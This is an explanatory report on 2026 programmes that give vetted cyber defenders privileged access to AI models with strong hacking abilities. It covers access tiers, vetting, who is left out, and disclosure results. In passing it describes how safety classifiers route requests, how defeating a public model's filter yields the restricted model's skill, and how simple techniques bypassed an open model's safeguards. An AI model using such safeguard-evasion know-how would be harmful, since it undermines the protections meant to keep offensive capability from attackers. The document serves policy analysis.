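# Leakage, misuse and favouritism in privileged access for cyber defenders

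## What is privileged defender access, and why is it given?

Privileged defender access means giving chosen defenders earlier or less restricted access to a capability, or to security information, than others get. Defenders are the people who keep computer systems safe, including security teams in companies and governments, firms that test other firms' systems, and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. Software makers have long told a few partners about a flaw before telling the public, and industries run membership bodies that share warnings of attacks. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind the Claude and GPT models, began to do the same with AI, reserving their models' strongest hacking abilities for customers they had vetted.

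### One bug, two uses

Early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that let anyone crash a server running it by sending a couple of pieces of data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison tracked down the fix, which OpenBSD's maintainers dated 25 March. It adds a check to 27-year-old code so that the system ignores one kind of malformed network packet.

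The missing check was a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens security. A packet built to set off the crash is an exploit, a working way to use the flaw. The repair is a patch. Before the patch existed, the bug was also a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet patched.

A defender patching a server needs to know which packets crash it, and so does an attacker. An ability that helps both sides is called a dual-use capability. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The same words could come from the code's owner, who wants to fix the program, or from a thief with a stolen copy, who wants to break in.

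AI developers work around this partly with a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A classifier that sees mainly text has to block a lot of honest work to stop dishonest work. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. So developers also check who is asking. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking, verify who customers are and what they intend to do. For its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID, businesses for a registration number, and both for a description of their security work. A person or organisation that passes becomes a vetted user. The provider then relaxes its safeguards according to the user's access tier, a level of access with its own entry conditions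 and permitted uses.

OpenAI, in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), illustrated its access tiers with requests to exploit an already published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit. The same model with trusted access wrote one, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for jobs such as authorised break-in tests, ran the exploit and took over the test machine. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show where it intends the limits to be but are little evidence of how reliably those limits hold.

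### The case for differential access

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for the general strategy of influencing who gets an AI model's cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. They argue that when developers decide whether to release a capability, they usually consider how criminals might misuse it but seldom consider what defenders lose without it. Yet withholding a capability from everyone does not keep it from a determined attacker for long. Attackers can steal a model or use freely downloadable ones that are a little behind the best, and a state's intelligence service can build its own. The result may be an "offensive overhang", in which attackers have an ability that defenders have had no chance to prepare for.

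If a developer releases the capability to everyone at once, criminals get it on the same day as hospitals and water utilities, many of which lack the staff to use it. A developer that chooses its first users carefully can create a head start, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. In that time, the makers of widely used software can patch flaws for everyone who runs it, including people who never use the model. This is why the strategy favours software suppliers and security firms whose work protects others downstream.

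How strict access controls should be depends on what the model can do and how well a given defender can use and protect it. The researchers describe three approaches that vary in strictness.

*Promote access* is for lower-risk capabilities, especially those that open models already match. Keeping these capabilities secret has almost no benefit, so the developer should spread them as widely as it can, through open release, subsidies or early-access schemes. The drawback is that nobody oversees what people do with them.

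*Manage access* applies to the middle of the scale, where misuse would be serious enough that the user's identity matters. The developer sets up tiers of access. The maker of a major operating system might get a model with hardly any safeguards, while a small testing firm gets one that will write a demonstration exploit but will not plan a campaign against a named target. The public gets a version that blocks dual-use work. Tiers give more defenders access than a flat ban would, but they require a lot of paperwork and some difficult engineering, and they can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations.

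*Deny by default* is for capabilities that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state, or that find and exploit flaws faster than they can normally be reported and fixed. Admitting one bad user could do enormous damage, so only a few closely monitored users get access. In a stricter variant, the developer or a government runs the model and sells simulated attacks as a service, so customers never use the model directly. Independent researchers and small firms lose the most under this approach. The overhang also returns for everyone without access, and the few users who have it become attractive targets for thieves.

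The researchers suggest placing a model on the scale using the UK AI Security Institute's capability levels, which run from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's level is its highest score in any area, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is a 5. They acknowledge that this is a rough proxy, because real danger also depends on how cheaply attackers can adopt a tool and how well their targets defend themselves.

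The argument for privileged access depends on defenders patching faster than the capability spreads, and on the capability staying with the users the developer gave it to in the meantime. No access policy can guarantee either condition. If either fails, restriction disadvantages those it excludes and brings little benefit.

### Models, flaws and warnings

Defenders can get knowledge of particular flaws before others do, as well as early use of a model. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers used a restricted model to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. This is an example of coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a vulnerability before telling the public. An embargo is a set period during which those who know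 about a vulnerability agree to keep it secret while they prepare fixes. Defenders can also get early threat information, meaning news of who is attacking, with what tools, and what traces they leave. In many sectors, a membership body called an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) circulates this information.

The differences matter most when something goes wrong. A provider can end a customer's access to a model by closing the account, but knowledge of a flaw can't be taken back once someone has it. If that knowledge leaks during an embargo, it stays dangerous until vulnerable machines are patched. Threat information goes out of date quickly because attackers change their tools, and most of it becomes more useful as more defenders have it.

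Some products mix the categories. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude Security, a scanner that runs a restricted model over a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot prompt the model. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour comes from people with direct access, who can try to steer a model towards harm, and that a person who receives only a finished patch has far less to misuse.

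### The programmes of 2026

OpenAI was first, launching Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was OpenAI's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework, the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities (Fortune, 2026). Individuals could avoid some of the blocking by verifying their identity, and teams that wanted more permissive models could ask for an invitation.

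Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April, was much stricter. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model went to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The stated purpose was to give defenders a head start. Willison quoted Anthropic's reason for haste, which was a jump in its models' ability. Its earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment.

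A week later OpenAI, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), opened its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it limited its new GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. It also forecast that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models with cyber capabilities comparable to Mythos Preview's.

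A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing's partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The same fallback applies to requests about biology and chemistry, and to attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. In Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5. The difference between a Fable subscriber's access and a Glasswing partner's is therefore a filter and an account check. Since June, anyone who defeats Fable's filter can use Mythos-level skill, whereas under the April arrangement the public had no version of the model to unlock. A US export-control order interrupted access to both models later in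 June.

The pairing has continued with each new version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports almost identical scores for the November models on a test of scientific research, 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

OpenAI limits its models' help with cyber tasks partly by training them to refuse some requests. On 10 August it split Daybreak, the programme through which it now gives defenders its cyber models, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without the filter that OpenAI otherwise applies outside the model. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further to find and exploit flaws and to refuse less. OpenAI reported that in its own test on advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, ordinary Sol complied with 1.5%, Sol under Daybreak Blue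 with 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%. Removing the filter hardly changed the result because Sol had learned in training to refuse. However, the test covers only the most hazardous kind of request, and OpenAI still recommends Blue for most defenders' daily work. Axios noted in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that the launch came days after OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking ability in safety tests.

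Access to Mythos widened from August onwards. On 21 August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security and began working with security firms to build it into their products. On 1 September it released Mythos 5.1, still only to vetted partners, and Fable 5.1 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October it reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and let security teams apply for Mythos 5.1 through it. Until then the programme had only loosened the safeguards on less capable models. The change also merged Glasswing into the programme, according to Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026).

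On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which carries a "critical" rating and was at first available only through Daybreak Red, as Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reported on Mythos 5.2 within the week, in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Most recently, on 30 November, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector defenders through GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work, as it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

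In seven months, Anthropic moved from something close to deny by default to something close to manage access, while its models were getting better at hacking. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. Under the theory, that rise alone would call for tighter access, but tiers can loosen as defenders fix old flaws and controls improve. Anthropic justifies the wider access by its better safeguards. Whether those safeguards have improved as fast as the models is an empirical question.

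### How access can backfire

Privileged access carries four main risks. The capability or the information can leak to unvetted people through a stolen password, a careless supplier or theft of the model. A vetted user can use the access to attack someone. The choice of who gets access can favour large firms and friendly governments, a worry that grows as AI companies become what Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), called a new power center in cybersecurity. And a developer may use the arrangement to serve its own interests, by courting regulators or drawing attention to a product. Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", though he thought Anthropic's caution was warranted.

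## Who gets in, and who is left out?

The policy researchers who argued for differential access would judge each applicant on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much other people's safety depends on the defender, either because a lot of software relies on its products or because it keeps something like a power grid running. Maturity covers how well the defender protects its own systems and whether it has the staff to use a new AI tool. They would also require every applicant to have reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, some way of overseeing how staff use the model, and a record of resolving incidents.

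Makers of operating systems, big cloud companies and major security vendors score high on both counts. The researchers call them keystone defenders and put them in the top tier of their sample scheme. The middle tier holds start-ups, smaller vendors that protect critical infrastructure, and security researchers. Their access is more restricted because a developer would struggle to vet so many of them, their security tends to be weaker, and an attack on any one of them would hurt fewer people. Everyone else, including the general public, is in the bottom tier.

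Water companies fit this scheme badly. They are highly critical, and the researchers name such organisations among the first that developers should help. But many run decades-old control equipment and have no AI specialists, so they belong in neither of the upper tiers. The researchers therefore propose giving the model to the firms that supply and protect them. Independent researchers would probably be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly became more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to oversee.

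### Glasswing's invited partners

Anthropic's first choices for Glasswing match the theory closely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners. They include all six of the researchers' examples of keystone defenders: Apple, Microsoft, Linux (through its foundation), Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco. The other five are Google, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and JPMorganChase. JPMorganChase fits less well, since a bank's software mostly serves the bank and its own customers. All eleven are American. Anthropic did not name the 40-odd other organisations it admitted at the same time.

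The June expansion is harder to assess because Anthropic named none of the roughly 150 newcomers. It described them only in general terms, saying that many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on and that the group included industries that had been scarce in April, such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. There is a decent argument for secrecy, since a full list would show thieves whose accounts to steal, but secrecy also prevents anyone outside from checking whether Anthropic chose well.

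According to Anthropic, a successful attack on the code of any of the partners could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a demanding measure of criticality, because fewer than twenty countries have that many inhabitants. A utility serving a single country would seldom reach the figure, but a company whose equipment runs in many countries' utilities might. Anthropic published neither the calculation nor a cut-off, and "most" implies that some partners fell below that figure. It also required each newcomer to meet its security requirements before getting access, but did not specify them in the announcement.

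Organisations also could not easily put themselves forward. In April Anthropic pointed open-source maintainers to an existing scheme, Claude for Open Source, but neither announcement gave other organisations a way to apply to Glasswing. A company that Anthropic had overlooked had to have a contact there or wait.

Those early choices still matter. When Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program in October, it moved Glasswing's members into the highest of three new tiers and did not require them to get new approval for the models then available. New applicants to that tier face an in-depth review involving the US government.

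### The tiers open to applicants

Both companies now accept applications. The table sets out the tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI were offering at the start of December.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | An individual's approval covers one person |
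| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Reviewing code, analysing malware, testing patches | The newest models keep their standard safeguards |
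| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled research into flaws | GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

The lowest tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI differ more than their descriptions suggest. Anthropic gives every tier its strongest cyber model, Mythos 5.2, and varies the kinds of work each tier can use it for. OpenAI also varies which models are covered. Its Daybreak Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but Blue users get the same safeguards as any other customer on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A vetted individual can therefore use Anthropic's best cyber model for defensive tasks, but gets looser safeguards from OpenAI only on models that OpenAI has since surpassed.

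Anthropic's approval used to unlock much less than it does now. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email of 2 September, Anthropic told the company Fintable that Claude would no longer block dual-use work, such as basic break-in tests, by default. The approval covered a single Anthropic account organisation, and Fintable would have had to apply again for any other, a restriction that still applies. An organisation that applies for one of the upper tiers but qualifies only for a lower one now gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its request.

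Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access for evidence of competence as well as identity. An in-house team must document its employer's security programme, for example with a current certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 (a common international security standard) or a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting flaws and has run for at least a year. The team must also prove its own skill through professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Both upper tiers require staff to pass background checks and use devices that the organisation controls.

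OpenAI concentrates on securing the account. An individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and own a hardware security key, a physical device that proves the user's identity at login. A digital key stored on a phone does not count. The user must also switch on Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI designed to disable passwords and account recovery by email or text message, so that someone who has hijacked a defender's inbox can't take over the account. But OpenAI's support staff can't restore the account, so a user who loses every login device and recovery key may lose access permanently.

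Companies apply to OpenAI through an administrator, and governments have their own form. OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is close to what the researchers mean by criticality. It does not publish how it balances these factors, but says that buying its products will not guarantee approval. It is unclear whether a government agency can get Daybreak Red, because OpenAI invites governments to apply for Blue or Red but describes Red as available only to approved business and enterprise organisations.

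### Four applicants

Suppose a company makes a popular operating system but was never part of Glasswing. If it applies for Defense Access, Anthropic aims to decide within two days. If it has a named testing team and the usual certificates, it has a good case for Red Team Access too. It could also ask OpenAI for Daybreak Red and then argue separately for GPT-6 Cyber. It is less clear whether the company could get Specialized Access, which Anthropic reserves for teams that run test attacks on systems such as power grids, interbank transfers and flight operating systems. These teams must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic does not say whether a general-purpose operating system counts, even one that runs inside power companies and banks. Apple, Microsoft and Google did not have to apply, because Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access automatically.

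A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of open-source code can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. Both companies verify identity, so someone who works under a pseudonym has to reveal their real name, at least to the company. Anthropic's rules leave a gap for projects shared by several volunteers. Individual approval covers only one person, and an organisation must provide a legal name, an address and a registration number to apply. Many volunteer projects have none of these, so their members can only apply individually. Maintainers who only want to know about flaws have an easier option in OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic (2026) launched in October. It runs Anthropic's strongest models over open-source projects on request and gives maintainers the findings without access to the models.

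Neither company lets individuals apply for its more permissive tiers, which excludes independent researchers without an employer. This can hinder ordinary work, because software makers sometimes doubt a report until they see the flaw exploited. Anthropic puts "exploit development" in Red Team Access and "vulnerability triage and validation" in Defense Access, but doesn't say where demonstrating a flaw becomes developing an exploit. OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals have Daybreak Red as an exception, but provides no way to request one. Outsiders can only guess how those individuals got access, and the most likely explanation is that the company knew them.

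The researcher could register a business. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit (for an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws) as proof of a security firm's expertise, if the credit is in the firm's own name. A firm without such a credit or equivalent accreditation needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent client work, which a one-person business cannot supply. So a researcher who is ineligible as an individual might be eligible as a company, with the same skills. Anthropic says that meeting the documentary requirements does not guarantee approval.

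A small security firm in a country with few participants might have all those documents and still not know whether it qualifies. In October, Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the capability or compel the organisation to hand over access. A foreign firm can do little about its country's laws. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, which could include a firm whose local market consists largely of its government. Anthropic did not list the countries it worries about. OpenAI tells applicants that Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, but its guidance does not list them either.

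Client work raises another difficulty for this firm, whose whole business is testing other people's systems. Anthropic's tiers cover only an organisation's own code and systems, and each service for customers needs a separate approval. OpenAI allows tests on any system whose owner has given explicit permission, but it limits Daybreak to internal use and forbids extending it to customers. It directs firms with outside clients to a partner programme. A consultant who uses Daybreak to test a client's network and then delivers a written report seems to satisfy the permission rule but might break the internal-use rule.

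Cost excludes people whom the rules would admit. Glasswing participants, including several of the richest companies in the world, shared up to $100 million in free usage. After those credits, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Individuals on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan have to buy usage credits to run the current Mythos models. In August, Anthropic made Claude Security, its Mythos-powered code scanner, available only to customers on its Enterprise plan.

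Both companies offset some of this for open-source work. Besides OSS Scanner, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits in August, starting with a few large grants. OpenAI gives selected maintainers credits and conditional access to its own code scanner. A small commercial testing firm, or a hospital that wants to examine its own systems, would not obviously qualify for any of this support.

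### Refusals and second chances

Documented refusals are scarce, and neither company's programme rules include figures on how many applicants it rejects. The published accounts come from applicants who were accepted. AppSec Santa (2026) published a researcher's account of hitting Claude's cyber block in the morning and getting Anthropic's approval the same afternoon. The security vendor Secure.com announced its acceptance in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* and called the vetting "an independent read on how we operate, not a marketing badge". Rejected firms have every reason to keep quiet, so these accounts can't be used to estimate the refusal rate. The same-day approval is still evidence that the process could be fast for an individual, although approval unlocked far less then than it does now.

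The best-documented loss of access resulted from a technical fault in OpenAI's own verification process. When OpenAI found the fault, it removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and asked those users to verify themselves again and reapply under the current requirements, but did not promise that they would get their access back. It did not say how many people this affected.

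Neither company offers much of an appeal. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt at verification, but if the account remains ineligible, support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence. This helps someone who uploaded the wrong certificate much more than someone who suspects that the problem is their country or their clients.

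Applicants also have less guidance now. The October rules on Anthropic's help page listed reasons why an organisation might not have access, including the nature of its work and the legal environment, but the company had removed that list by 2 December. The policy researchers suggest that an independent body could vet applicants, especially those that compete with the developer. Anthropic mentions only one outside participant in its reviews, the US government, and only for Specialized Access.

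Some stated exclusions have eased. Anthropic's original application form for the programme, *Cyber Use Case*, listed organisations with "zero data retention" agreements as ineligible. Under these agreements, Anthropic does not store the customer's requests, which makes misuse harder to investigate. Since October, organisations with such agreements have been able to join if they hold an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models.

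### Should the largest suppliers come first?

The case for giving only a few organisations access is that large suppliers' patches also benefit those who use their software, and that each additional user might misuse the model or lose control of it.

The first part is strong, within limits. The researchers put Apple at 2.35 billion active devices and Microsoft at more than 1.4 billion, so one engineer with a good bug-finding tool at either company can improve security for a large share of the world's people. OpenAI makes a related argument for security vendors, since a company that filters its customers' internet traffic can block a likely attack as soon as it understands the flaw, before those customers have installed a patch. Giving the same tool to a thousand small businesses would protect little beyond those businesses.

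But a supplier can only fix its own products, and many serious attacks exploit other weaknesses. The researchers reviewed five attacks on critical infrastructure, including the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company whose remote login lacked a second identity check. In three, they found no major software vulnerability. The attackers got in through poor configuration, such as control systems left exposed to other networks. Configuration was also the larger problem in the other two. Five hand-picked cases from before Mythos-class models arrived are not enough to establish how future attacks will work. They do show that perfect code from Microsoft would not have been enough, because the pipeline company also had to change a setting.

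Each added user adds risk, but counting organisations is a poor way to measure it. A partner with 75 approved users has 75 people whom a criminal could bribe or trick, while a volunteer maintainer adds only one. Large firms usually guard their accounts better, which is why the researchers include maturity in their test, but they are also the targets skilled attackers want most. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders slipped malicious code into one supplier's software update, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. A supplier's patches are valuable because they reach so many organisations, and a break-in there is unusually damaging for the same reason.

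Starting with big suppliers makes sense in the first weeks after a jump in capability, because a developer with fifty places to give away will do more good with organisations such as Apple and the Linux Foundation than with fifty individuals. This is a weaker argument for keeping the group small for months. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In October, it said that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but conceded that risk had not yet fallen enough.

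Services such as OSS Scanner further weaken the case for exclusion, because a developer can share what a model finds without sharing the model itself. They work less well for a water company with an exposed control system and too few staff. For such operators, Anthropic started a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program in October, which provides on-site engineers along with its models and threat research. Engineers can correct settings that a supplier's patch won't fix, but training and sending an engineer takes far longer than approving another account.

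## What does the head start buy, and how long does it last?

By 22 May, six weeks after Project Glasswing began, its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Anthropic said that most of the roughly 50 partners had found hundreds each, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. It did not explain how the partners rated severity or say how many of the 10,000 in total they had confirmed or fixed. It withheld details because the software industry's convention is to keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

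Anthropic did report a few partners' results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects other companies' web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the model's false alarm rate to be lower than human testers'. Mozilla's figure is stronger evidence of improved security because it counts repairs. The benefits also extended beyond patching, as one partner, a bank, used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

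### From finding to fixing

Detailed figures exist only for a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

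Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It gave three reasons for the low count. Most of the 90-day disclosure periods had barely started. Some maintainers patch without announcing it, so the true number was probably higher. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

If the early date were the main reason, the figures should have improved a lot by November. The table compares the May and November totals for flaws of all severities. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures on the same dashboard.

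| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Over those five months or so, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic sent them more than 600 reports a month.

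Some of those reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 straight to maintainers without an independent check. Its 94.2% "true positive" rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed and, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not plan to fix. Individual projects can fare much worse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low severity.

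The number of patches is also disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, against 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic keeps most details of a finding out of the ledger until that finding's secrecy period ends, which may explain part of the difference. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who did the count, suspects that Anthropic oversold the project. By either count, maintainers have patched only a small minority of the flaws reported to them.

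Anthropic's own explanation is that finding flaws used to be the slow part, but a model now does it quickly and the human work that follows holds up the fixes. A person still has to reproduce each flaw, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for the more serious bugs. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. The company had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 findings.

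Even a finished patch doesn't protect a device until someone installs it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but a device with the old version remains vulnerable until its manufacturer ships an update and its owner installs it. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, so it cannot show whether devices have been updated.

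A published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model, turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six Firefox releases. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

The people who install patches have more to do as well. Microsoft fixed 55 vulnerabilities in its monthly release in February (Bicer, *Patch Tuesday February 2026*) and 570 in July (Bicer, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*). February was an unusually light month, and nobody has shown how many of July's fixes came from Glasswing, so the comparison exaggerates the project's effect. Even so, a company's IT staff may now have to test hundreds of fixes in a month. They test because a bad patch can stop payroll or take down a hospital's systems, whereas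 an attacker whose exploit fails can try again. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, argues that this difference in the consequences of failure is one reason defenders will not catch up unless their tools and policies change.

Organisations that repair their own code avoid much of the delay. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to customers fixing their own software instead of going through volunteers. Mozilla's 271 fixes fit the same pattern. A head start therefore helps most when whoever finds a flaw can also ship the repair.

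### When did others catch up?

OpenAI matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost at once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* attributes some of the largest jumps AISI has observed to two models from April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, an academic test of whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, a difference too small to show which would be better at finding new flaws. OpenAI also limited its model to vetted users, so its catching up with Anthropic didn't give attackers anything.

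Anthropic released Fable 5, a comparable model, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began. The release ended defenders' head start only over attackers who could defeat the model's filter.

Open-weight models give a clearer date for the end of the head start. Anyone can download such a model's parameters and run it privately, so its developer can't monitor users, close accounts or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its safeguards. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the model in the Firefox experiment. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks of early access, then released the parameters to everyone, less than five months after Glasswing's launch.

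Anthropic's researchers thought GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that similarly capable models "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting its rival's model as dangerous. But the conclusion was also awkward for Anthropic, which had forecast in June that many others would have such models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 is only one model, but it arrived less than three months after that forecast.

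Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates a longer lag. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the group's index of cyber ability, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so it matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. By this measure, open-weight models had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview when Anthropic said they had. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, they would have matched it in October or November.

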